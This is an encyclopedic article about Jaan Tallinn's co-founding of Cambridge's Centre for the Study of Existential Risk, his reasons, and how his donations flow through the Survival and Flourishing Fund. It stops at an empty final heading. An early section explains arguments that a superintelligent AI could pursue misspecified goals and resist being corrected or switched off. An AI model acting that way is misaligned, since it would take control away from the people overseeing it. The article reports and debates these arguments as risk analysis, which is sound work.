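# Jaan Tallinn and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

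## How Tallinn came to co-found the Cambridge centre

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer and investor who was one of the founding engineers of the internet calling service Skype. Since the late 2000s he has spent much of his time on the dangers of artificial intelligence. In 2012 he co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A large enough asteroid would pose such a risk, as would a nuclear war whose survivors could never rebuild.

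The founders were most concerned about the risks people create through technology. Tallinn worried particularly about superintelligence, AI that surpasses human intellect across a broad range of abilities. He has funded a good deal of AI safety work, at Cambridge and elsewhere. This is research and policy work meant to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, including loss of human control. His worry led to the founding of CSER and he gave it its first money, but other people did most of the work of building the research centre, so tracing parts of it back to him takes some care.

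### From Skype to Yudkowsky

Tallinn went to the University of Tartu, has a background in physics, and started a video-game company after Estonia became independent. He was later a founding engineer of the file-sharing program Kazaa and then of Skype, which dates from 2003. He developed Skype's back end. eBay bought Skype in 2005, and Tallinn sold his shares. According to Popular Science's 2018 profile *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, by 2007 he was looking for something to do, and he came across an online essay called "Staring into the Singularity". It predicted that human civilisation would end in less than thirty years, when superintelligence arrived.

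Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the essay, was a self-taught theorist at the Singularity Institute, a Californian nonprofit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. He had written more than a thousand articles and blog posts. Tallinn wrote a program to collect them, put them in date order and format them for his phone, and spent most of a year reading them. He then emailed Yudkowsky to say he agreed that preparing for AI that surpassed human intelligence was one of humanity's top tasks. The two met soon afterwards in a café near San Francisco and talked for four hours. Tallinn then wrote the institute a cheque for $5,000.

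Tallinn had come to the subject by reading an argument that persuaded him. The AI systems of 2007 would not have alarmed a working programmer, because they could win at chess or recognise speech, but no system could do both.

### The self-improvement argument

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, published a version of the argument in 1965, before Yudkowsky was born. The argument starts from the human brain, which shows that matter small enough to fit in a skull can think. Evolution built that brain under tight limits, as Price (2013) pointed out in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, an essay for the New York Times. For example, the head had to fit through a birth canal, and the brain had to run on very little energy. Engineers work under different limits, so there is no obvious reason why machines should stop at the human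 level if they can reach it.

Designing computers and writing software take intelligence, so a machine that could match people at everything could build AI as well as they do. It could then improve its own design, and the new version, being a better designer, could improve it again. From that point, progress would depend on the machines rather than on how fast human researchers can think, and people may fall behind permanently. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and he called the machine that begins it the last invention people would need to make.

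Whether a very clever machine is dangerous depends on its goals. Programmers give an AI system a goal, and a powerful system pursues the goal as they specified it, which may differ from what they meant. In an interview for Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, Price gave the example of a machine that maximises some complicated quantity and can do better by changing the amount of oxygen in the atmosphere, a variable that nobody had thought to mention. The machine would be following its instructions, without any hostility to people. Price and Tallinn have both made a comparison with gorillas, which are dying out because people arrange the world to suit themselves.

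People usually correct software that misbehaves, or turn it off. But a system with a goal has a reason to prevent this, since it will not reach the goal once it is off, and a system much more capable than its makers might succeed. Speaking to Popular Science, Tallinn compared such a system's position to waking up in a prison built by "a bunch of blind 5-year-olds".

Each of these steps is open to dispute. The argument leaves open how much each round of improvement would add, and if each round were harder than the last, the explosion might stall. Price himself allowed that biology may already have reached some kind of maximum. A physicist raised other objections in *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011), a Backreaction blog post about one of Tallinn's talks. The physicist expected AI to take much longer than Tallinn thought, because a machine would have to run as reliably as a human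 body for long enough to learn how the world works. The physicist also argued that a really intelligent species would see that life is precious and would destroy it only out of negligence or stupidity.

One reader answered that last claim by arguing that an AI system's values depend on how people build it, so a machine could understand physics well and still care only about making paper clips. The physicist replied that even such a machine would learn to value diversity, since monocultures are fragile. It might, but that would protect people only if they were part of the diversity the machine needed, so the worriers seem to have the stronger argument here. Their case that the explosion would be fast is weaker, and Price drew a correspondingly modest conclusion in his essay. He saw no compelling reason to be confident that humanity would come through in reasonable shape, and he thought that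 this was enough to justify concern. He reported that Tallinn compared taking precautions to wearing a seat belt, which makes sense even when a crash is unlikely.

### From a Copenhagen taxi to a Cambridge website

In late August 2011 Tallinn spoke at a conference in Copenhagen held by the Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi), which funds research on the foundations of physics. A blogger at Backreaction, who admitted to not taking the matter very seriously, wrote that Tallinn had no doubt people would create AI in the near future. Price was also at the conference and happened to share a taxi with Tallinn on the way to a dinner. When Price asked what he was working on these days, Tallinn said he spent a lot of his time trying to get people to pay attention to the risk from AI.

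Tallinn also told Price how likely he thought he was to die in an accident involving AI. In the New York Times, Price wrote that Tallinn put the chance as high as that of dying from heart disease or cancer. A few weeks earlier, in the University of Cambridge's announcement of the project, Price had said that Tallinn, in his pessimistic moments, thought he was more likely to die from an AI accident than from those diseases. Both versions rest on Price's memory of the conversation, and neither includes a calculation. Price added that Tallinn was not always so gloomy.

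Price already knew of Good's idea, but he had never met anybody who treated it as a pressing concern, least of all somebody with a solid career in software. He and Tallinn met privately soon afterwards. Price was about to move to Cambridge as Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy, and he already knew Martin Rees, then Master of Trinity College and a former president of the Royal Society. Rees had published *Our Final Century*, a book on catastrophic risk, in 2003, and worried chiefly about biotechnology. Price realised he could bring Tallinn and Rees together, along with their circles.

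*Playing with Technological Dominoes* (Hebden, 2015), the fullest account of the founding, describes the next steps. Price spoke to Rees, and they arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture in Cambridge so that all three could meet. At that meeting they agreed to establish the centre. Hebden gives no date for the lecture, but it was very probably the one that the university's Centre for Science and Policy held at Corpus Christi College on 1 February 2012 (CSaP, 2012).

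That lecture was fully subscribed. The writer John Naughton noted in Memex's *Are we really "evolution's biggest mistake"?* that he went expecting to hear about internet telephony. Tallinn instead presented what he called the "Intelligence Stairway", in which each agent that controls the Earth's future produces the agent that replaces it. Evolution produced humans, human technology took over from evolution as the main force shaping the future, and that technology might now produce machines that took over from humans. According to Loveless (2012) in *The Intelligence Stairway*, a report of the evening for CSaP, Tallinn said that the probability of this was unknown but above zero, which is much more cautious than the "no doubt" of Copenhagen. He thought that general AI would most likely emerge by accident, from a bug in a program, and that perhaps 300 people in the world could create it. He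 wanted policy to guard against such an accident. Loveless describes the dangerous machines as self-aware. If Tallinn said this, he later dropped it, because he told Popular Science that consciousness was beside the point, since a thermostat has none and one set to minus 30 degrees is still very inconvenient to share a room with.

Price dates the start of CSER, at least online, to the launch of its website in June 2012. In its announcement on 25 November that year, the university described three people who had come together to *propose* a centre. This was accurate, since they had neither premises nor long-term funding.

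Tallinn brought the concern about AI, the initial donation and his reputation in the technology business. Price brought the introduction and a post inside the university. He has called himself an "enabler" and his work "academic engineering", meaning building the communities of researchers that a problem needs. Rees brought his standing in British science and a wider list of dangers, and Hebden credits his influence for how quickly CSER took up synthetic biology, runaway climate change and geoengineering. The three also wanted slightly different centres. *CSER's 10 Year Anniversary* (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2021) summarises an anniversary panel at which Tallinn recalled three visions: a centre with strong links to the British government, one that would raise the impact of the topic in the world, and one for in-depth academic research. The summary does not attribute the visions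 to particular founders.

### Who built the organisation

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former genomics researcher, did most of the work of building the centre. Hebden writes that he joined in November 2012 to help the organisation grow. Ó hÉigeartaigh's own account, *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study* (2013), suggests a more gradual start. He was working at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford when Price approached the institute, after the November announcement, about applying for grants together. In August 2013 he was still at FHI and was to be CSER's acting manager for the next six to twelve months, under the guidance of all three founders, with Tallinn's donation paying for part of his time. CRASSH, a Cambridge humanities research centre, agreed to house the project.

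Money for researchers took much longer to find. In January 2013, CSER and FHI applied to the European Research Council for funding for a five-year programme. The centre's *CSER funding update* reported that the application passed the early rounds but failed in the last. The founders kept the project in public view, for example with a joint lecture in February 2014, but CSER was still a network of people without a physical home when Hebden visited in the spring of 2015. Ó hÉigeartaigh told her that universities do not give a centre money just because its founders are famous. By then he had raised enough from grants and individual donors for three postdoctoral researchers, who were due by that summer.

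The first researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) started in September 2015, more than three years after the website launched, according to CSER's *About us*. By the following August there were eight, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh's update for CSER (2016). Of the seven recruits he named, only Yang Liu had AI as his main subject. The others worked on such matters as biological risk, disaster law and population ethics. CSER had just spun off a separate centre for AI, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, so these hires don't show that it had turned away from Tallinn's concern. Ó hÉigeartaigh explained that the early grants leaned heavily towards philosophy and social science, and those grants determined whom he could hire.

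### Tallinn's formal position

Tallinn co-founded CSER in 2012, has donated to it and sits on its advisory board. Being a co-founder gave him some practical influence in the first years, when the acting manager took guidance directly from the founders. As a donor, he could decide whether to give and for what purpose. His advisory board seat is his only formal position in the centre's present structure.

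Other people hold the main day-to-day powers. CSER's late-2024 advertisement for a new director, *Director (Fixed term)*, gave that person responsibility for leadership, fundraising, new projects and running the centre. The centre also has a management board, which was chaired by the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta and received six-monthly reports from the centre in 2019. The university employs the staff, and nothing in these arrangements gives an adviser a vote on appointments or budgets.

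An adviser can still influence what researchers think about. In the Templeton World Charity Foundation interviews, Ó hÉigeartaigh named Tallinn, Price and the computer scientist Stuart Russell as advisers who had raised the concern that people might build AI systems they could not control. He credited Dasgupta and the zoologist William Sutherland with similar guidance on species loss.

In January 2025 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) listed fifteen board members, including Tallinn, Rees, and the centre's own director and deputy director. Price was not on the list. The centre's profile *Jaan Tallinn* still listed him as a member that February. It is less clear whether he was still on the board in 2026. In August of that year, the Future of Life Institute's biography, also titled *Jaan Tallinn*, called him a co-founder of CSER and mentioned several other boards he sits on,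 but no advisory seat at Cambridge. Because the biography is so short, the omission is only weak evidence that he has left.

The centre's director in 2026 is S. M. Amadae, formerly one of its research affiliates, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Professor S. M. Amadae*. Her predecessor, the historian Matthew Connelly, took over in July 2023 and left for a post at Columbia University. CSER now belongs to the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which the university launched in November 2023 and which also contains the Leverhulme Centre and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI. CSER teaches a master's course in global risk and resilience, and in 2026 the institute advertised for an assistant professor to join it. The centre's long-term future was still uncertain when Connelly left. The 2024 advertisement for his successor offered an initial one-year term, made a permanent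 directorship conditional on the success of the master's course, and listed securing the centre's longevity within the university among the director's tasks.

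## Why he wanted AI risk studied at Cambridge

When Tallinn shared a taxi with Price in 2011, he already knew people who studied the dangers of superintelligence for a living, but hardly anybody else took them seriously. Price (2024) remembers AI risk in *Calling Attention to Elephants* as a fringe topic with a very small community of researchers. Tallinn wanted scientists to listen, and he thought they were more likely to do so if the argument came from people they already respected, many of whom were at Cambridge.

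### Lending a reputation

Tallinn gave his fullest account of his reasons in 2018 at Effective Altruism Global in San Francisco, a conference about how to do the most good. He described the staff of the Singularity Institute as "a bunch of weird people". Academics can't examine every argument they come across, so they often judge an argument by who is making it. Yudkowsky had no university affiliation, so most academics could ignore him without finding a mistake in his writing.

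Tallinn looked for mistakes in the argument about superintelligence. He said that programming full-time teaches people what it is like to specify a thought completely, because a computer will not fill in a missing step. He could therefore check whether an argument was precise enough for a machine to follow, or whether a metaphor was hiding a gap. If he couldn't find a mistake, he gave the argument some probability of being right. This is weaker than testing a program, because nobody can safely test the argument about superintelligence in practice. Tallinn himself said that programmers are often sure their code will work until they run it.

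He then attached his name to the arguments that passed. His career had given him what he called a "brand", which he could lend to ideas that he believed were true but that people would not otherwise take seriously. The brand was strong in Cambridge. When Price took him to dinner at Trinity College, colleagues queued to shake his hand and thank him for keeping them in touch with distant grandchildren.

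Tallinn gave Price as an example of somebody won over this way. He said Price had heard the arguments many times, and had explicitly written that he began to take them seriously because somebody with a practical reputation in software did. Price's New York Times essay is a little less explicit. Price wrote that he was surprised to find a programmer so worried, and impressed by Tallinn's commitment. But he spent most of the essay on his own arguments, and he had not seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn was in the taxi. So Tallinn's reputation probably got Price to consider the arguments, and Price then made up his own mind. That seems a reasonable use of a reputation, since having built Skype is good evidence that somebody understands software but only weak evidence about what superintelligence would do.

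Once a Cambridge professor had taken up the argument, it could reach people who would never have read Yudkowsky. A user of LessWrong, the forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing, wrote about Price's essay in a post called *NYT Article about Existential Risk from AI*. The user found nothing in the essay that was new to the forum, but was interested to see the subject getting more mainstream attention. The user also complained that the newspaper's commenters had all missed the point, so the attention did not bring much agreement.

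### The reputation of Cambridge

Price (2022) argues in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* that good arguments go unheard because of a "reputation trap". Scientists who show interest in a disreputable subject risk their own reputations, so most stay away. Those who do work on it are already disreputable, so other scientists give their evidence little weight, and the subject keeps its bad name whether or not it deserves it. Usually this only delays a discovery, but if the subject is a possible catastrophe, the delay could be extremely harmful.

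In the spring of 2012 Price told Rees that some of the topics they wanted to study were regarded as "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said this was why the project was important. They decided that the centre could use the standing of Cambridge and of its supporters to make neglected risks more respectable. Before Tallinn's lecture that February, some staff at the Centre for Science and Policy had already worried that the topic was too "way out" for their distinguished lecture series.

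Price told Hebden in 2015 that the founders had "deliberately built an advisory board" of extremely well-respected people to counter any "perception of flakiness". Early supporters included the physicist Stephen Hawking, the geneticist George Church and Robert May, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government. When Scientific American introduced the centre, it put Hawking first in a short list of contributors that also included Tallinn and Price.

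Rees was also useful because he presented strange ideas tactfully. At the 2018 conference, Tallinn said that famous people's willingness to discuss such ideas depends on the kind of reputation they have to protect, and that politicians are especially careful. He counted Rees, who sits in the House of Lords, as a politician, and admired how cleverly Rees balanced the "craziness" of the message against how people would perceive it. In a Harvard lecture excerpted by CSER, for example, Rees admitted that he was straying far from his expertise and said he spoke as a "citizen scientist" and a worried member of the human race.

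Price's favourite comparison is cold fusion, the claim that nuclear reactions can release useful heat near room temperature, which most physicists have rejected since about 1990. Google paid several major laboratories to re-examine it and announced the programme in 2019. Price reports that the scientific results were mainly negative, but that the field's reputation improved at once and laboratories could now say openly that they worked on it. He counts this as a success because he wanted scientists to look. But a famous name can make a bad idea respectable as easily as a good one, so a topic's new respectability is not evidence that the worry behind it is correct. Price answers that the centre's research should sort the serious risks from the negligible ones after they have had a hearing.

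### "Gateway drugs"

Nothing in Tallinn's early statements about the centre suggests that he saw its other subjects as bait. In a joint statement in The Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* (2012), the three founders listed dangers from AI, biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change. The university's announcement that November mostly paraphrased Tallinn or gave his views jointly with Price's. The abstract for the founders' lecture of 26 February 2014 was also a joint text, about human survival in general.

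Tallinn made his case for having scientists study existential risk properly in 2015. In *People Must Take Responsibility For Their Actions*, Tallinn (2015) praised LA-602, a report in which Manhattan Project scientists worked out whether a nuclear explosion could burn up the atmosphere, and called it the first piece of existential risk research. In an interview with the website Edge that April, excerpted in Afflictor's *As We Get More And More Powerful Technology*, he said he was trying to bring about more reports like it. He admitted that arguments about existential risk attract cranks, but thought it "very, very dangerous" to dismiss everyone who makes them as a crank, because this lumps careful scientists together with people who predict the end of the world for no reason.

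Tallinn said in that interview that technology has mostly been good for people because the market rewards products they want. He argued that the market may not be able to steer a very powerful technology, or one that armies develop, so somebody has to think ahead. He applied this argument to synthetic biology and nanotechnology as well as AI.

Three years later, Tallinn spoke more bluntly to a Popular Science reporter who met him at a conference in Cambridge. The reporter wrote that Tallinn had come because he wanted academics to take AI safety seriously, and that although CSER's researchers also studied climate change, nuclear war and bioweapons, to Tallinn these subjects mostly helped to legitimise the threat from AI. "Those are really just gateway drugs," Tallinn said. By the reporter's account, people might come because of a widely accepted threat such as climate change, and Tallinn hoped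 the horror of superintelligent machines would persuade them to stay.

The remark probably overstates his view, at least about biology. In San Francisco the same year, he said that synthetic biology had always been in a "very close race" with AI as a danger, because it is cheaper and easier to use for destruction. He worried more about AI because people can use intelligence to control a biological threat, but it isn't clear that they could do the same with a machine more intelligent than they are.

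His co-founders had different reasons for wanting a broad centre. Rees worried about the other risks for their own sake, and told Hebden that he wanted both AI and synthetic biology to become as mainstream a concern as climate change. Price wanted the centre to study a wide range of risks because nobody knew in advance which far-fetched risk would turn out to be real. He also had a practical reason, telling Templeton World Charity Foundation that sharp lines between existential and merely catastrophic risks would cut across the interests of the academics he needed.

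The centre's breadth seems to have helped Tallinn's cause by bringing in people whom a focus on AI alone would have put off. One Cambridge zoologist told Price that he worried most about designer bacteria and found AI risk comparatively far-fetched. A centre devoted to superintelligence would have had little to offer him. It is harder to show that people then moved on to AI, as the gateway idea requires, and Tallinn gave the reporter no example of anyone who had. Much of the centre's research went to subjects he cared about less, but this drawback was probably small because the Leverhulme Centre was soon studying AI as well.

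### Present harms and distant ones

Some people who work on AI think Tallinn's concern does damage by drawing attention away from harms that are already happening. These critics told Popular Science that white men design most algorithms and that many systems learn from data biased in white men's favour. Terah Lyons then ran the Partnership on AI, which several of the institutes Tallinn funds had joined. She warned of "building a world that we don't want to live in" if the field neglected such problems. She did not dismiss superintelligence, and thought that some present problems, such as removing bias, were precursors of the ones it might bring.

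Tallinn was not convinced. He replied, in the reporter's paraphrase, that superintelligent AI brings unique threats. He explained at the San Francisco conference that he expected an abrupt change from systems that are very good in certain domains to superhuman systems that could develop technology by themselves. Some work on present problems might carry over, but he did not think this was obvious. For example, removing bias from a program that approves loans might not help anyone learn to control a machine that resists being turned off.

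Tallinn also had a personal reason for choosing the distant problem. In *Existential Risk*, a 2015 Edge interview, he said he looked for areas where he expected his own marginal impact to be highest. He thought inequality and global warming were very important, but did not believe he could make a significant difference to them. This reasoning justifies how he spends his own time and money, but doesn't give other people a reason to neglect present harms.

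Popular Science also quotes him as saying "I am not interested in near-term risks". He said it over dinner at a Cambridge college, to a guest who was trying to turn the conversation to the news, so it is a poor guide to his considered view. A year later, in Palladium's *We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power* (2019), he connected near-term and long-term risks himself, using an example from Stuart Russell. Facebook's software is designed to get people to click, and people with radical views click more, so the software can get more clicks by making its users more radical, even though nobody told it to. Tallinn said that this was already the beginning of the paper-clip problem, in which a machine pursues a badly chosen goal at people's expense. This is fairly close to Lyons's point about precursors.

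The dispute intensified in 2023, when the journal Nature published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today. Its editors added that talk of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, replied that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be for people to safely ignore it. With about 100,000 flights a day and, he assumed, about three serious accidents a year, commercial aviation has roughly one accident per ten million flights. He suggested this rate as a crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI that could wipe them out.

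Price had earlier guessed, while stressing that he was no expert, that the existential risk from AI was between zero and 10 per cent. Even a risk of 0.1 per cent would be 10,000 times his limit. The comparison is very rough, because the limit is per flight and the AI risk is per century, but the gap is so large that anyone who wants to ignore the danger needs to be almost certain it doesn't exist. The rule could oblige people to investigate every story with a terrible enough ending, and Price's safeguard is to listen to experts. He pointed out that Russell and other leading AI scientists were worried, although he accepted that there were major figures on both sides.

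Price's argument answers people who want to drop the subject well, but it helps much less in dividing a budget between a harm that is certainly happening and one that may never happen. Price recognised that limited time and money force such choices. He recommended that one community work on both problems, because the same governments will have to regulate both and decisions made now may limit what is possible later.

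### Whether the strategy changed opinion

Price told Hebden in April 2015 that AI risk had become much more mainstream in two years, "partly thanks to CSER". Press coverage partly fits this claim. In December 2012, Brooks joked in a New Statesman column, *Waiting for the end of the world* (2012), that the Cambridge project was opening rather late, since the Mayans had predicted the end of the world for that month. Less than two years later, McBain wrote a serious feature for the same magazine, *Apocalypse soon* (2014), about academics who feared that superintelligent computers could wipe everybody out. But two articles are a small sample, and McBain's opens at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford rather than at CSER.

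Also in those two years, Nick Bostrom, who founded the Oxford institute, published *Superintelligence* (2014), and by early 2015 the founders of the AI company DeepMind were voicing concern. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought leading AI researchers together at a conference that led to an open letter with thousands of signatures. CSER helped to organise that conference, so it had a share in one of the main rival causes. The centre had not yet employed any researchers in Cambridge, so whatever it contributed before Price made his claim must have come from its events, its contacts and the reputations of its founders and advisers. That is at least what one would expect from the reputation strategy.

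In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, and Price was soon saying that his prediction of machine intelligence was much less controversial than when he had made it. By 2023 leading scientists were calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems, and politicians in Washington, London and Brussels were discussing existential risk. Price had become more modest in his own claim by then, writing that it would be difficult to separate the causes of this change and that the work in Cambridge "may have played some part", especially early on.

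In 2018, Tallinn said that people could discuss at least some version of AI safety in public without being ostracised. But he thought that in respectable settings, the strangest worry about AI that people could voice was still that it would cause unemployment. He wanted to go further by describing AI as an environmental risk. He argued that people would die within minutes if the temperature changed by a hundred degrees, and that a machine would have no reason of its own to keep the planet comfortable for them. He hoped that an environmental risk would be easier to discuss with China than human rights, because everybody needs the same environment.

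People have since discussed the original worry at prestigious institutions. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026 about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment. Greg Kestin is a Harvard physicist, and Nate Soares works at MIRI, the former Singularity Institute. The 89 people who answered both before and after the event had chosen to attend, so their answers are a poor measure of academic opinion. But MIRI, which Tallinn once had to vouch for, could now make its case at Harvard directly. AI's rapid progress probably did more to make this possible than Cambridge's reputation, which mattered most when AI was much less advanced.

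## What he gave the centre and how his wider giving works

Tallinn gave CSER close to $200,000 when he co-founded it in 2012, according to Popular Science. Public records list another $312,000 in later grants, bringing the documented total to a little over half a million dollars. He has given far more to AI safety elsewhere. In 2024 alone, his donations funded $51 million in grants.

### The money for CSER

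Most of the evidence for the later gifts comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grant rounds funded mainly by Tallinn and publishes a list of the grants it has recommended since 2019. SFF recommended $40,000 for CSER in the third quarter of 2019 and $50,000 in the fourth. Tallinn added $20,000 of his own that quarter, a gift missing from the main list but included in SFF's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019). In 2021 he gave the centre $145,000, the largest of these grants.

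He also gave $20,000 in 2020 and $37,000 in 2021 for a collaboration between CSER and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports university groups working on existential risk. This money went to BERI rather than to CSER.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) made its two 2019 grants to CSER from its own fund, but the money was almost certainly Tallinn's. According to its homepage, SFF began with about $2 million from BERI, which had received the money from him. SFF had recommended only about $1.8 million in grants by the end of 2019, so his money was enough to cover them all. The $312,000 total counts this money only once, when it reached CSER, because adding his gift to BERI and BERI's grant to SFF would count the same dollars three times.

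The true figure could be higher, because SFF's list starts in 2019 and leaves out anything Tallinn gave between the centre's founding and then, directly or through BERI. It could also be slightly lower, because SFF warns that some recommended grants may fall through.

Two larger grants went to other work at Cambridge. In 2021 Tallinn gave $1 million to the research group of David Krueger, who works on AI safety. That is nearly twice the total of his documented gifts to CSER. In 2024 he gave $280,000 to the AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme. SFF lists the university as the recipient of that grant and does not mention CSER, so the total above leaves it out. Including it would bring the total to about $790,000.

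Even the higher figure, $312,000, would not have paid for the centre's research. Spread over 2019 to 2021, it comes to about $104,000 a year, or roughly $5,000 for each of the twenty-odd researchers Popular Science counted at CSER in 2018. Unless Tallinn made large gifts that SFF did not list, other funders must have paid most of the salaries. This fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's early reliance on grants and individual donors.

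Tallinn's money probably mattered most in the first three years, when it helped to pay for an organiser. Without one, the project would have found it harder to win its first research grants. SFF has listed no grant to CSER by name since 2021, although its rounds have become much larger, possibly because CSER has not applied.

### Larger gifts elsewhere

CSER was never his main beneficiary. By 2018 he was supporting 11 organisations. He had given more than $600,000 to Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and more than $310,000 to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which he called "the most interesting place in the universe".

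The table compares these gifts with later grants on SFF's lists, including only those from Tallinn and from SFF's own fund.

| Recipient | Gifts reported in 2018 | Later grants listed by SFF |
|---|---|---|
| CSER, including its BERI collaboration | Close to $200,000 (founding gift, 2012) | $312,000 (2019–2021) |
| MIRI | Over $600,000 | $2.5 million (2020–2025) |
| FHI, including its BERI collaboration | Over $310,000 | $979,000 (2020–2021) |
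| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | No figure | $630,000 (2019–2020) |
| David Krueger's group, Cambridge | None | $1 million (2021) |
| AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme, Cambridge | None | $280,000 (2024) |

MIRI could collect $1.39 million of its total in the table only if it raised money from other donors. The table also includes $361,000 that SFF gave to MIRI, FHI and FLI from its own fund in 2020. The fund spent more than its initial $2 million that year, so part of the $361,000 may have come from someone other than Tallinn.

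FHI closed in April 2024, nearly three years after its last grant on the list. Tallinn continued to fund some work that had started there. SFF listed the Centre for the Governance of AI as part of FHI in early 2021, then separately later that year, with a grant of $591,000. In 2026 SFF recommended up to $826,000 for it.

Some of these groups had bigger donors than Tallinn. Popular Science reported that the foundation of Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, had given MIRI $1.6 million, and that Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million in 2015. But Tallinn's giving grew quickly, and *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020) called him the technology investor who had arguably done the most about the danger. By 2023 FLI, which had earlier received grants through SFF, was helping to fund them alongside Tallinn.

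### From seed money to delegation

Tallinn described his method of giving in San Francisco in 2018. When he met capable people who wanted to reduce existential risk, he gave them seed money. If they stayed in the field and became productive, he gave them more. He supported groups with different approaches because he did not know which would work.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, grew this way, for example. SFF recommended $505,000 of Tallinn's money for it in 2024 and about $2 million in 2025. CSER does not fit the pattern well, because it received a large gift at the start and fairly small ones later.

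Nearly all the groups were nonprofits. Tallinn argued that an organisation trying both to make money and to improve the world would have to give up some of one for the other. He applied this reasoning to his donations, and has separately invested in AI companies, including Anthropic.

In 2017 he decided to give much more because he thought there was a significant chance that the human economy would not survive the arrival of human-level AI, which would make his savings worthless. But a larger budget meant more applications than he could judge himself, so he asked BERI to help. He joked that he was trying to "institutionalize" himself.

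Andrew Critch, a mathematician who co-founded BERI, later set up SFF with Tallinn's support, and BERI handed the work of choosing grants to SFF. SFF calls itself a "virtual fund". It collects applications and organises their evaluation, then donors such as Tallinn supply most of the money.

### How the S-process divides the money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) mainly uses the S-process, short for "simulation process", which divides a donor's money using numerical judgements from several advisers, whom SFF calls "recommenders". The *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) briefly describes how it works.

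Each adviser estimates how much good each applicant would do with its next dollar. The estimate usually falls as the applicant gets more money, since the first $50,000 might pay for a researcher and the last $50,000 for a nicer office. The donor similarly estimates how valuable it would be to let each adviser direct the next dollar. Software then simulates many ways of delegating the money. The advisers discuss the applications and revise their numbers as the round goes on, and the donor can adjust the final amounts.

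In a simplified example, a donor has $100,000 and trusts two advisers, Ann and Ben, equally, so each directs $50,000. A laboratory, a policy group and a summer school have applied for grants.

Ann gives the laboratory's first dollar 10 points and the policy group's first dollar 6, and she takes off one point for every $10,000 an applicant receives. She sees no value in the summer school. Her first $40,000 goes to the laboratory, where another dollar is then worth 6 points, the same as the policy group's first dollar. She splits the remaining $10,000 evenly, so the laboratory gets $45,000 and the policy group gets $5,000.

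Ben thinks only the summer school is worth funding. He gives its first dollar 8 points and takes off one point for every $10,000 it receives. After $50,000, another dollar would still be worth 3 points to him, so the school gets all of his share. It receives more than either of the other applicants, even though Ann would have given it nothing.

The donor could change these amounts without reading any applications. If the donor trusted Ann more and let her direct $80,000, the laboratory would get $60,000 and the other two $20,000 each.

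SFF designed the process to favour projects that at least one adviser is excited about over projects that everybody finds acceptable. This helps unusual ideas that a committee vote might reject, but it also means a lot of money can go to the wrong project because of one adviser's mistake. In the early rounds, each adviser could veto SFF's official endorsement of a grant, although the donor could still make the grant.

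MIRI's 2025 grant is a real example of such a disagreement. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), twelve advisers worked in three groups that year. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Nate Soares of MIRI were both in the main group of six, which recommended only $46,000 for MIRI. A group of three, which SFF had asked to pay particular attention to freedom, recommended $1,561,000, and MIRI's total was the sum of the two. SFF also added an artificial adviser that averaged everybody's estimates with equal weight. It directed about a tenth of the money, none of it to MIRI.

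Tallinn has advisers judge individual applicants but keeps a good deal of control. He decides how much to trust each adviser and can change the results or make other grants himself. SFF tells advisers to use his published priorities as a guide, though they may depart from them.

### Faster grants and matching pledges

An S-process round takes months, and some applicants need money sooner. SFF therefore gives some people budgets for "speculation grants", which they can award without waiting for the round. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson announced in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (2022) that Tallinn was giving him $200,000 to distribute to charities as he saw fit.

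Advisers in the S-process later evaluate these grants, and each grantor's budget rises or falls depending on whether they value what that person has funded, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. SFF subtracts the early money from whatever the applicant wins in the main round, so adding the two would usually count the early money twice.

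In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also introduced matching pledges, which an applicant can collect only by raising money elsewhere. SFF's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* gives the example of an institute that asks for $35,000 outright and two dollars from SFF's donors for every dollar it raises after that. If the S-process awards it $100,000, it gets the $35,000 and a pledge of $65,000, and it has to raise $32,500 from other people to collect the whole pledge. If it has already received a speculation grant of $20,000, SFF cuts the outright part to $15,000.

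Applicants who choose a pledge have a better chance of winning money, because the software counts the outside donations as part of the benefit. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025), Tallinn called the scheme an experiment to get applicants to raise money more widely, because competition for SFF's funds had become intense. The scheme could also make applicants less dependent on him, but those whom nobody else will support lose the pledge.

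### The ether pledge

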